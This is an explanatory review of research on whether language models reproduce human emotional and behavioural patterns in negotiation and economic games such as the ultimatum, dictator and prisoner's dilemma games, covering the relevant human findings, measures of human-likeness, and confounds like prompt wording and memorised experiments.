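# Do language models reproduce human emotional and behavioural patterns in negotiation and strategic games?

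## Emotion in human bargaining, and why a language model might copy it

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of human writing to predict how a text continues. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and developers now also use them as agents that shop, sell and haggle for people. Economists and psychologists have studied human bargaining for decades, and the people in their experiments do not simply maximise their earnings. They turn down money to punish a stingy offer, and they give way to an angry opponent in some settings but walk out in others. Whether language models show the same patterns matters to researchers who want to use them in place of human participants, and to anyone who has to predict how a bargaining agent will respond to an angry opponent.

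To judge whether a model behaves like a person, one first needs to know what people do.

### The games

Much of the evidence comes from a few games with fixed moves and payoffs in money. The classical prediction for each game is what fully rational players would do if they cared only about their own payoffs. This is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

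In the dictator game, one player receives $10 and decides how much of it to hand to a stranger, who has no say. The classical prediction is that the player gives nothing, but many people give something.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests how to split $10, perhaps $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. *An Interpersonal Approach to Emotion in Social Decision Making* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2010) cites many studies in which proposers offer fair or nearly fair splits and responders reject unfair ones. According to *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022), responders often reject offers below about 30% of the pot. A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive offer, and a self-interested proposer who foresaw this would offer as little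 as possible. Because rejecting an offer costs the responder money too, researchers use the game to measure how much people will pay to punish unfairness.

In the trust game, the first player starts with $10 and may send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player chooses how much to return. A selfish second player would return nothing, so a selfish first player would send nothing. In practice, first players do send money, and many second players return some of it.

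In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose, without seeing each other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they earn $3 each, and if both defect they earn $1 each. If only one defects, the defector takes $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the partner does, so the classical prediction is that both defect, even though both would have done better by cooperating. A good share of people cooperate all the same. (When the same pair plays again and again with no known last round, cooperation can itself be an equilibrium, so cooperation in a repeated game is weaker evidence of a departure from self-interest.)

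The public goods game extends this conflict to a group. Four people hold $10 each and choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares out equally. A dollar in the pot returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it, so the classical prediction is that nobody gives anything, even though each person would finish with $20 if all four gave everything. People tend to contribute part of their money at first and less as the rounds go on.

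Third-party punishment adds an onlooker. Suppose the onlooker has $5, sees a dictator keep the whole $10, and can spend $1 to take $3 away from the dictator. Many people pay, even though they gain nothing by it and the classical prediction is that nobody will.

Unlike the other games, the beauty contest doesn't involve fairness. Several players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins $20. If the others pick at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium. People usually stop after a step or two. Researchers call the number of steps a player's depth of reasoning.

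Other studies let a buyer and a seller exchange offers and messages instead of choosing from fixed moves. No single classical prediction covers these negotiations. Researchers track the deal rate (the share of negotiations that end in agreement) and concessions (moves from one's earlier offer towards the other side's).

### How a person's own emotion changes their choices

In bargaining, emotion changes the choices of the person who feels it and, once shown, the choices of the other side. Psychologists call these the intrapersonal and interpersonal effects of emotion. Reviews such as *Anger in social conflict* treat them separately because an angry person and a person facing anger may well act in opposite ways.

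To study the first route, experimenters put people into a mood before the game starts, often with a film clip or by asking them to recall an event from their lives. The mood is unrelated to the offer but still affects how people respond to it. In the experiments that *Cognitive Models as Simulators* reviews, people accepted low ultimatum offers more often in a positive mood and less often in a negative one. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) cites human studies in which sadness and disgust each raised rejections of unfair offers. Mood also affects longer negotiations. Van Kleef and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which some pairs of negotiators received a bag of candy and read funny cartoons beforehand. These pairs shared more information and found agreements that gave both sides more than an even split on every issue would have.

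Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, tried to set out the human effects game by game because they needed a benchmark for an experiment that adds emotion to small models' internal activity. Their review covers four of the games above and three others. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts one alone fails. In the escalation game, bidders keep raising their bids to avoid losing what they have already committed. In the sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one hidden bid and pays it even if they lose. In the table, "more" and "less" refer to the behaviour named in the first column, and "weak" means a neutral or weak effect.

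| Game and behaviour | Happiness | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Sadness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperating | more | – | less | weak | weak | weak |
| Stag hunt: choosing the stag | more | weak | weak | less | weak | weak |
| Escalation game: persisting | weak | more | weak | less | weak | weak |
| Trust game: sending money | more | – | less | less | weak | weak |
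| Ultimatum game: rejecting | – | – | – | – | more | weak |
| Sealed-bid auction: overbidding | more | more | less | less | more | more |
| Beauty contest: depth of reasoning | weak | less | weak | weak | weak | weak |

The dashes do not mean "no effect". In the ultimatum game experiments on mood described above, happy people rejected fewer offers and disgusted people rejected more. The general pattern for negative moods suggests that fearful people would also reject more. Lin and colleagues also reason that anger should make responders harsher, because it makes people more willing to punish. For the other two dashes, they offer only a broad tendency for anger and disgust to go with avoidance and punishment, and happiness with trust and sharing. This suggests that angry players would cooperate less and trust less.

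These directions are only a reasonable first guide. Lin and colleagues searched openly accessible sources on a single day in January 2026 and summarised the findings without pooling effect sizes, so the table doesn't show how large any effect is. They counted evidence as "direct" if it came from people playing the game in question, and as "mapped" if it came from a task with a similar structure. Where studies were few or disagreed, they took the direction from appraisal-tendency theory, which holds that each emotion brings its own way of interpreting a situation, which carries over into later decisions. Some of the arrows are therefore theoretical predictions about people. Lin and colleagues also warn that an effect found in a one-shot game may not hold in a repeated one, and that published studies may overstate the effects. The ultimatum row has the most human evidence behind it. The expected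 directions for the escalation game and the auction are much less certain, so a model's failure to match them is weaker evidence that it differs from people.

### How showing an emotion changes the other side

The leading account of the second route is the "emotions as social information" model of Van Kleef and his co-authors. Bargainers rarely know what the other side wants or how far it will go, so, according to the model, they read its emotions as clues. In one early experiment, people negotiated by computer with a program they took to be another person. Some read that their opponent was "really happy" with how things were going, and others that the opponent was "really pissed off". Those who faced anger concluded that the opponent had tough limits, so they made larger concessions to avoid a breakdown. Those who faced happiness concluded that the opponent was easy to satisfy, so they held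 out for more.

A displayed emotion can work in another way too: the observer may catch it or react to it with feelings of their own. Anger can thus prompt a strategic thought (they must be near their limit) and a hostile feeling (how dare they), and the two push in opposite directions. Van Kleef and colleagues argue that the strategic reading wins out in competitive settings, and when the observer has reason to think carefully, while the emotional reaction wins out in cooperative settings or when the observer has little reason to think. Their predictions follow from this:

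- Happiness invites cooperation from a teammate and tougher demands from an opponent.
- Anger makes a teammate less cooperative and can make an opponent give way.
- Sadness, disappointment and fear bring help in cooperative settings and have little effect in competitive ones.
- Guilt repairs a friendly relationship, but an opponent takes it as a sign that more concessions are coming.

Whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant does not predict its effect on an opponent. Happiness and guilt both encourage an opponent to ask for more, while anger and guilt, both unpleasant, have opposite effects. A model that became tougher in response to every negative word would not be behaving as people do. Much of the evidence for this account comes from the laboratories of the researchers who proposed it, though others have replicated the basic finding about anger.

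Anger wins concessions mainly from people in a weak position who have time to think. In the experiments Van Kleef and colleagues review, the effect disappeared under time pressure and when the target had more power. It reversed when the anger was aimed at the person ("you make me angry") rather than the offer ("your offer makes me angry"). Participants who could deceive their partner were more likely to do so when the partner was angry. When three people had to form a coalition, those who could leave someone out tended to exclude the angry person.

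Most early experiments also gave participants no way to leave the negotiation. *Infuriating Impasses* (Yip and Schweinsberg, 2017) added that option. Its 302 participants played landlords who asked, in nearly every case, for $1,500 a month for a studio apartment. A simulated renter countered with $1,000 and either a plain message or an angry one. Of those who got the angry message, 11% walked away, against 3% of the others. Among 187 students negotiating an intern's salary, the figures were 14% and 2%. Participants judged the angry counterpart to be more selfish, which helped to explain the walkouts, and a third study found that anger did more damage early in a negotiation than late. Walking away cost a landlord a bonus of 25 cents at most, yet more than eight in ten people who faced anger kept negotiating. A language model that almost always walked away at the first sign of anger would not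 match these results.

*The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) combined 185 effects from 67 papers with 15,462 participants. Facing anger raised concessions by 0.31 standard deviations, but it also lowered helpful behaviour by 0.34 and raised the desire to retaliate by 0.59. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The effect on concessions depended most on the recipient's power. It was 0.88 for recipients with little power and about zero for those with a lot, though each figure rests on only three effects. Western samples conceded to anger, while the few Eastern samples showed no clear effect, so "the human pattern" in this literature is largely a Western one. An earlier meta-analysis of 64 studies, *The effects of emotional expressions in negotiation* (Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues, 2020), also found that negative emotions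 draw concessions and damage trust.

These concessions may not fully carry over to real bargains, because nearly all the studies look at a person answering a scripted opponent. Jang and Bottom, in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, cite a review of 142 studies in which 85% used human or computer confederates and only 6% tied payment directly to the outcome of the bargaining. They had 66 pairs of real people bargain with cash at stake. They told some buyers to send angry messages, with a bonus of up to $2.50 for doing it convincingly, and told others to stay neutral. The angry buyers won no significant concessions, and expressed anger generally lowered trust. Many were also poor at expressing anger, and 11 of 37 seemed so mild that they earned no bonus. This experiment is perhaps the closest human counterpart to a common test of language models, in which a researcher tells the model to be angry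 and lets it bargain with another live player.

### Why a model might copy these patterns, and why it might not

Language models might copy human emotional patterns because of pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, in which they learn to predict human text. That text is full of quarrels, haggling, apologies and threats, written by people whose emotions shaped what they said and did next. A model has to capture some of these patterns to predict the text well. If furious customers in the training text tend to refuse the second offer, refusal becomes the likely continuation when a customer is furious. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a negotiating agent called EmoDebt, consider this a weakness in debt collection. They argue that a counterpart can exploit agents pre-trained on human dialogue by feigning negative emotion to derail the talks.

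The same text also includes papers, textbooks and blog posts that describe the ultimatum game and report what sad or angry people do in it. *Sparks of Rationality* found that most of the models it tested rejected unfair offers more often under induced sadness or disgust, as people do, and suggests that the match may reflect how well the training data cover this result. A model could therefore match human choices because it learned from examples of how people behave, or because it learned from what psychologists wrote about that behaviour. If it learned from the psychologists' accounts, there is less reason to expect human-like choices in an unfamiliar bargain.

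Post-training may make a model less likely to copy human emotion. This stage takes a model that has learned to predict text and turns it into an assistant with a particular manner and values. Developers generally want that assistant to be polite, patient and helpful. An even-tempered assistant might accept a bad offer that would insult a person, or reply calmly where people in the pretraining text would have been rude. Developers make different choices in post-training, so the effect may differ between models.

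A model also has no stake in the payoff. Unlike a person, it gives up nothing it could spend when it rejects $2. One could argue that it therefore has nothing to be angry about, or equally that it can punish every insulting offer because it loses nothing by doing so. This difference from people is smaller than it looks, though, because many of the human experiments put only pennies or course credit at risk.

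### Three meanings of "having" an emotion

Someone who reports that a model got angry in a negotiation may be making any of three claims. The first is that the model expressed anger, meaning it wrote something a reader would call angry. The second is that it acted as an angry person would, for instance by rejecting an offer it would otherwise have accepted. The third is that it felt angry.

A model's emotional language may not match its choices. It can write that it is outraged by an offer of $2 and then accept it, or reject the offer with a single unemotional word. People can also express emotions they don't feel. The buyers whom Jang and Bottom paid to send angry messages did not need to be angry. So a study that counts angry words and one that counts rejected offers may reach different conclusions about the same model, and both may be correct.

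These methods cannot test the third claim, because neither the wording of a message nor the choice of a move can establish whether a model experiences anything. Most experimenters who work on models do not claim otherwise. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assign emotions to buyer and seller agents, but they treat the assigned emotion as a setting in the prompt and state that they do not assume language models experience emotions. Their experiment, like the others on models, can provide evidence about expression and behaviour.

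## Deciding what counts as a human-like result

Suppose sad people reject a $2 offer more often than people in a neutral mood, and a model told to be sad also rejects it more often. Whether that makes the model human-like depends on how closely the two must match. The least demanding standard is that the model's choices change in the same direction as people's. A stricter one is that they change by the same amount. An even stricter one is that the model's answers have the same spread as people's, with the mood affecting some responders but not others. The hardest standard to meet is that the change depends on the same circumstances as it does in people, such as how much money the responder loses by rejecting or how the partner has behaved.

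### Direction and size

Models often reproduce the direction of human effects. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 published psychology and management experiments on three models and recovered 73–81% of the main effects (the overall difference a treatment makes). But the models' effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones, and the models produced a significant effect in 68–83% of cases where the original experiment had found none. A model that shows an effect for almost any treatment will reproduce many real effects along with the false ones, so a match in direction is fairly weak evidence on its own.

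*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants. The predicted effects again correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large.

The size of the error also varies a lot between models. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with credibility labels. They turned each human rating into a prompt and ran the same statistical analysis on the models' answers. The labels shifted ratings in the same direction in people and in all three models. But the labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and nearly 17% in a small Llama model's.

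Some of this inflation may arise because researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, dividing the change by the spread of the answers. Suppose sadness raises the lowest offer that responders will accept by 50 cents, in both people and a model. If people's answers have a standard deviation of $2 and the model's have one of 50 cents, the human effect is 0.25 and the model's is 1. The model looks four times as emotional, although its lowest acceptable offer rose by the same amount. Effects are therefore worth comparing in dollars or percentage points as well.

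### Spread

A model can match the direction and size of an average human effect but show none of the variation between people. For example, ten people might each name the lowest offer they would accept out of $10. Five say $1 and five say $4, an average of $2.50, while ten runs of a model all give $2.50. If sadness adds a dollar to every figure, the people say $2 or $5 and the model says $3.50, so the averages still match. But half the people would reject an offer of $3 in either mood, while the model's rejection rate would rise from 0% to 100% with sadness.

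In real data too, an average can hide how much people differ. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, cite a meta-analysis in which dictators gave away 28.3% of their money on average, while 36% of them gave nothing. A model that always gave 28.3% would match the average but behave like few of the people.

Language models often fail to match how widely people's answers vary, even when they reproduce the effect an experiment found. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave models the tasks from nine experiments on business decisions such as ordering stock and bidding in auctions. The models mostly reproduced the effects but often missed the spread of human answers, including the extreme answers and the separate clusters. The literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in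 Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that models become more deterministic as they become more capable, so a stronger model may match human variation less well.

Some scores reward models for giving less varied answers than people do. One version of the Turing test draws one answer from a model and one from a person, and the model wins if its answer is more common among people. A model that always gives the most common human answer can never lose. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) applied this test to five economic games in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, and several language models scored higher against people than people scored against each other.

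The spread in a model's answers is also hard to interpret. Repeated runs differ because the model picks each word partly at random, and researchers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. Hoq and Weninger set it to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that tuning such settings brought the models' answers closer to the human distribution. But random variation between runs differs from the variation in a human population, where one person may be reliably proud and another reliably easy-going.

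To test that, researchers have to compare each simulated person with the real one, and judge the match against how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* describes an experiment that built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

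### Dependence on circumstances

An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, as the recipient's power changes the effect of anger. Models reproduce interactions less often than main effects. Cui and colleagues recovered 46–63% of interactions, and *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports that models reproduced 27% of interactions and 76% of main effects. This gap may be only partly due to the models, because interactions also replicate poorly in repeat experiments with people.

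A model can also respond to the same factor as people but in a different pattern. Saxena and colleagues used a field experiment in which job applicants chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the pay gap changed, the share of people choosing the flexible job shifted gradually, while the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. The equivalent in a bargaining test would be a model that always punishes an unfair offer when the cost of doing so is below some threshold, and never does when the cost is higher.

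### Measuring how far a choice moves, and which way

Lin and colleagues, who add emotion to small models' internal activity, use two measures that keep the amount of change apart from its direction:

normalised drift magnitude = average of |yₑ − y₀| / R

normalised aligned drift = average of d × (yₑ − y₀) / R

Here y₀ is the model's choice in the neutral condition, yₑ is its choice under the emotion, and R is the distance between the lowest and highest possible choices. The human direction, d, is +1 if the emotion makes people do more of the behaviour, −1 if it makes them do less, and 0 if it has little or no effect.

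Suppose four responders each name the lowest offer they would accept out of $10. Sadness should raise this amount, so d is +1. When sadness is induced, two responders go from $2 to $6 and the other two go from $6 to $2. Each moves by $4 out of a possible $10, so the drift magnitude is 0.4, but the aligned drift is (0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4) / 4 = 0. The emotion has changed every decision without producing the human pattern. The Gemma models that Lin and colleagues tested came close to this result.

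Aligned drift and magnitude are most useful together. If all the moves are about the same size, dividing aligned drift by magnitude gives the share of moves in the human direction minus the share in the opposite direction. For example, an aligned drift of 0.06 divided by a magnitude of 0.3 gives 0.2, so 60% of the moves were in the human direction and 40% were in the opposite direction.

Aligned drift measures only direction, the first standard. Because d doesn't show how far people move, a model that switches from accepting everything to rejecting everything scores higher than one that shifts exactly as much as people do. The measure also doesn't penalise a model for reacting where people don't. Lin and colleagues' review gives a neutral or weak effect for 19 of its 42 pairs of game and emotion. In those pairs d is 0, so any movement adds to the magnitude but leaves the aligned drift unchanged.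 The weakness of magnitude is that any disturbance to a model may change its choices, so Lin and colleagues also pushed the models in random directions for comparison.

### Divergence and gap scores

A whole conversation cannot be summarised as one choice on a scale. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared 248 human disputes with disputes in which the same model took both sides. One of their measures was how often the disputants used each type of strategy, such as threatening the other side or appealing to facts.

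To compare two such sets of shares, P and Q, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. One first averages P and Q to get a mixture, M, then measures how far each of them is from M, and takes the mean of the two results:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose one dispute is half threats and half appeals to facts, and another is all threats. Their average is 75% threats and 25% appeals to facts. The two disputes are 0.208 and 0.415 away from that average, so the divergence between them is the mean of those distances, 0.31.

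This measure ignores order, so it treats offers of $1 and $2 as no more alike than offers of $1 and $10. For amounts of money, Zhang and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the answers must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. In the invented example of the ten responders, each of the model's answers of $2.50 would have to move $1.50 to become $1 or $4, so the Wasserstein distance is $1.50 even though the averages are equal.

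Two human disputes also differ from each other, so the distance between a model's dispute and a person's means little without a baseline. Kwon and colleagues compute a gap score:

gap = | average human-to-human distance − average model-to-human distance |

For strategies, the average human-to-human divergence was 0.127, so a model whose disputes had an average divergence of 0.15 from the human ones would have a gap of 0.023. The anger trajectory gap is calculated the same way. A classifier rates the anger in each turn, and dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the resulting curves to line them up before measuring the distance between them. For the anger magnitude gap, Kwon and colleagues subtract the average area under the human anger curves from the average area under the model's. They drop the sign, so the gap alone does not show whether the model was angrier or calmer than the humans.

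A small gap can hide a lack of variety. Suppose half of all human disputants only threaten and the other half only cite facts. Any two random human disputes are then either identical or completely different, and the average distance between them is 0.5. A model that only threatens is at distance 0 from half the human disputes and 1 from the other half, so its average is also 0.5. Its gap is therefore 0, a perfect score, although it never does what half the people do. A model that always mixes threats and facts equally would be 0.31 away from every human dispute and get a worse gap of 0.19, despite being closer to people on average. The lack of variety shows up in the average distance between a model's own disputes, which is 0 for both models and 0.5 for people. Kwon and colleagues plotted this distance for anger and found less variety among the models than among people.

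### Which people to compare with

The best comparison is with people who did the same task under the same instructions. Researchers can then test all four standards, provided the human experiment varied the relevant circumstances. The human results still represent only the people who took part, including those who weren't paying attention. In the job experiment, an estimated 25–30% of applicants chose at random. Saxena and colleagues removed this inattention before making their comparison. Leaving it in would have made the models seem less human-like for answering the question instead of choosing at random.

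A matched corpus, a collection of human conversations in the same scenario as the model's, is better suited to studying how anger builds up over many turns. Kwon and colleagues took their human disputes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a corpus with 4,061 participants from over 75 countries. In the scenario, a buyer who wanted a basketball jersey for a sick nephew claims to have received the wrong one, and the seller refuses a refund. Nobody assigned the participants an emotion, and a buyer may have become angry because the seller was rude, so the corpus can show what tends to accompany anger but not what anger causes.

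Whether a result counts as human-like also depends on the type of conversation. Hale and colleagues point out that anger promotes compromise when people are making a deal but escalation when they are in a dispute. A model that escalates could therefore be human-like when compared with a corpus of disputes but not with one of deal-making.

Averages from earlier literature are the easiest standard to use because they require no new participants. Lin and colleagues used them to cover seven games and six emotions. But these averages are reliable for little more than the direction of an effect, and sometimes not even for that. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) repeated tests of 274 published positive findings, and only 55% replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.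 A model that matches a published effect exactly may therefore be reacting more strongly than people do, and a model that shows no effect may be closer to people than the literature suggests.

### Stakes and role-play

Models play for imaginary money, which matters more for some behaviours than for others. Larney and colleagues pooled 31 studies and found that larger stakes made almost no difference to ultimatum offers (0.02 standard deviations) and slightly reduced dictator giving (0.14). *Economic Games on the Internet* compares unpaid play with stakes of up to $1, and also found that people gave less in the dictator game when the money was real. A model that seems too generous compared with paid dictators might therefore be giving a normal amount for unpaid play.

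Rejections are more sensitive to stakes. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* reports an experiment in northeast India with pots worth from $0.41 to $410. As the stakes rose, people rejected equally unfair offers less often, and rejection rates approached zero. The finding that people reject 20% offers therefore applies to small pots, and a model told that it is splitting $10,000 should be judged by a different standard.

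The human result can also depend on how the experiment was designed. Most studies that look for an effect of stakes have not found a strong one. But in the three prisoner's dilemma experiments reported in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016), each person faced several stakes and cooperated more at the lower ones, whatever the absolute amounts. A researcher who asks a model about several amounts in one conversation should therefore compare it with people who also saw several amounts. For imaginary money, the closest human comparison may be a questionnaire like the one in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* (Novakova and Flegr, 2013), which asked 524 students about pots of roughly $1 to $10,000. The students' minimum acceptable offers changed with the amount even though the money was hypothetical.

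Role-play raises a similar problem, because the KODIS participants had not bought a jersey and had no sick nephew. They earned $3.50 for taking part and up to $3 more for achieving their goals, with a fixed bonus of $0.70 if the dispute ended without agreement. Some of their anger was probably acted, and Kwon and colleagues list the role-play as a limitation. Role-play does make the comparison fairer in one respect, since the model is also given a role. A close match would show that the model plays a wronged customer much as people do, but it would be weaker evidence that the model responds like customers who have really lost their money.

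## Other explanations to rule out first

Suppose a researcher tells a model to be angry, the deal rate falls from 40% to 10%, and angry people doing the same task walked out about as often as the model did. The model may have responded to anger much as people do, but there are other possible explanations. The prompt may also have told the model to walk away, the model may have recognised the experiment from a textbook, or any odd sentence in the prompt might have lowered the deal rate just as much.

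A tester has eight other explanations to rule out. The prompt and the task's rules are a sensible place to start, because a careful reading can reveal faults in them before anyone runs a model. Most of the other checks need extra runs. The hardest question to settle is whether the model recognised the task as a test.

### The prompt described the behaviour

Emotion prompts often tell the model how to act as well as what to feel, as in "You are angry, so refuse to compromise and threaten to leave." A model that follows this prompt will make fewer deals, as an angry person might, but so would a model that ignored "You are angry" and followed only the instructions.

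To separate the label from the instruction, a researcher can run the prompt with both, with either one alone, and with neither. Here are some invented deal rates:

| | No behavioural instruction | Instruction to refuse compromise |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion label | 40% | 12% |
| "You are angry" | 36% | 10% |

A study that compared only the plain prompt with the full one would report that anger cut the deal rate by 30 points. The label alone cuts it by 4 points and the instruction alone by 28. These add up to more than 30 because the label cuts the rate by only 2 points when the instruction is already there (from 12% to 10%). Averaging each component's effect with and without the other gives 3 points for the label and 27 for the instruction, so the word "angry" accounts for only about a tenth of the drop.

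Even that tenth could be due to chance, because with 100 negotiations per version, the margin of error on the difference between 40% and 36% is about 13 points either way. A researcher would need roughly 2,300 negotiations per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points. Researchers have tested in price bargaining whether the label alone changes the model's choices. If it reliably does, the model is not just following a description of how to behave.

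A prompt can also prescribe behaviour through examples. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, tested models on the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. When the prompt included three sample answers, the models' requests mostly clustered around those numbers, whether high or low. Gao and colleagues liken this to a demand effect, in which participants guess what the experimenter wants and supply it. An emotion prompt that includes a sample angry refusal could lead a model to copy it in the same way.

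### The rules of the task produced the result

If a buyer can pay at most $80 and the seller needs at least $90, they will not reach a deal, whatever their mood. If talks end after four messages and an angry buyer uses one of them to complain, the buyer has one fewer chance to agree on a price.

A game's rules can also hide an effect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses data from a price negotiation in which either side can leave and trade with someone else. The game includes this option because otherwise rejecting an offer only delays the outcome, which gives players a reason to accept bad prices. Without the option, an angry model might accept a bad price and look forgiving.

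Self-play is a further problem because the same model makes the offers and answers them. If anger makes proposers stingier, responders will reject more offers even if their standards haven't changed. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) avoided this in the ultimatum game by giving responders a fixed schedule of nine offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with twenty games at each. The schedule shows which offers a model accepts, regardless of what it would have proposed.

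Sometimes the model misreads the rules. When Gao and colleagues asked models to explain their requests, two Claude 3 models assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel *more* than the other. Asking a model what each choice would pay can catch such mistakes.

A useful control is to run a simple program, such as one that accepts any offer of at least 30% of the pot, on both the neutral and the angry version of the task. The program ignores emotional wording, so if its deal rate also falls in the angry version, the offers or the turn limits are responsible. If the program does equally well in both versions, and the model still makes fewer deals in the angry version when given more rounds and a proper way to exit, the rules are an unlikely explanation.

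### The model recognised a famous experiment

A model trained on descriptions of a famous experiment may reproduce the published human result without weighing the offer. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models instead retrieve the solutions prescribed by game theory, which would make them play less like people.

The 11–20 game and the beauty contest both measure depth of reasoning, and Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game because it is less famous. They asked each of eight models 100 times to reproduce the instructions of each game. The models reproduced the beauty contest instructions correctly 75–100% of the time, but the 11–20 game instructions at most 2.9% of the time.

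Models may seem to reason like people in a game because they have memorised it from their training data. Earlier studies found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. Gao and colleagues tested models on the 11–20 game, which the models could not recite. In this game, 20 is the obvious request, and each step of reasoning lowers it by one shekel. The 108 people in the original experiment most often asked for 17, three steps down, but in 1,000 separate sessions with each model, most of the advanced models stuck to 19 or 20. The two games differ in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap, and newer models may well have been trained on text about the 11–20 game since.

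Another approach is to ask the model for the expected result. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) checks whether a model recognises a coordination game and predicts that its players will settle on a single answer. A study of emotion could similarly ask the model, in a separate session, what sad people do with unfair offers. But knowing the answer doesn't prove that the model relied on it, just as a person who has read about the ultimatum game may still find an offer of $2 insulting.

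A more informative test is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer is no longer the profitable one. Bin Tareaf did this with twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earned more than accepting it. Only the group's one reasoning model fully adjusted its acceptance threshold to the new payoff. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never showed a threshold. Another showed a threshold only when the payoffs changed, but set it at the human level instead of the profitable one. That is roughly what reliance on memory would look like, whereas the models without a threshold may just have been poor at the task.

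If an emotion effect persists under an unfamiliar cover story and the model's choices still change with the payoffs, memory of the published result is a poor explanation for the effect. Partly for this reason, Lin and colleagues used unfamiliar stories, recasting their games as scenes from the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II and from ordinary jobs.

### Wording, labels or the order of options drove the choice

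Language models can react strongly to changes that a person would barely notice. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave GPT-5.2 the same persona, a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, as plain prose, as a bullet list and as a table. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the format alone changed the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change in format changed another model's rate by 1 point.

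Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. But behaviour changed in just 8 of the 71 comparisons where only the presentation differed, compared with 56 of the 111 where the content differed, for instance through a selfish persona or a moral framing. Still, nobody can predict which model will react to which detail.

The dictator game illustrates this unevenness well. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the instructions, repeating each ten times. They also varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt (the standing text a developer places before a conversation). Most models typically gave away half the money, far more than people give on average.

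Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. A longer one written for DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", and tended to become more generous as the sums grew, while people become less so. Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an equal split in every condition. If a study compared a "happy" Gemini with a neutral one and the prompts also differed slightly in other wording, that wording could explain the whole effect.

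Repeating one prompt a thousand times gives a precise estimate for only one wording, so it can't show whether that wording caused the result. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a better design, with seven economic tasks and 40 descriptions of each. A researcher studying emotion could run the neutral and angry conditions with every description and shuffle the order of the options. If anger changes the choice in the same direction in nearly all of them, the particular wording of the task is unlikely to be the cause.

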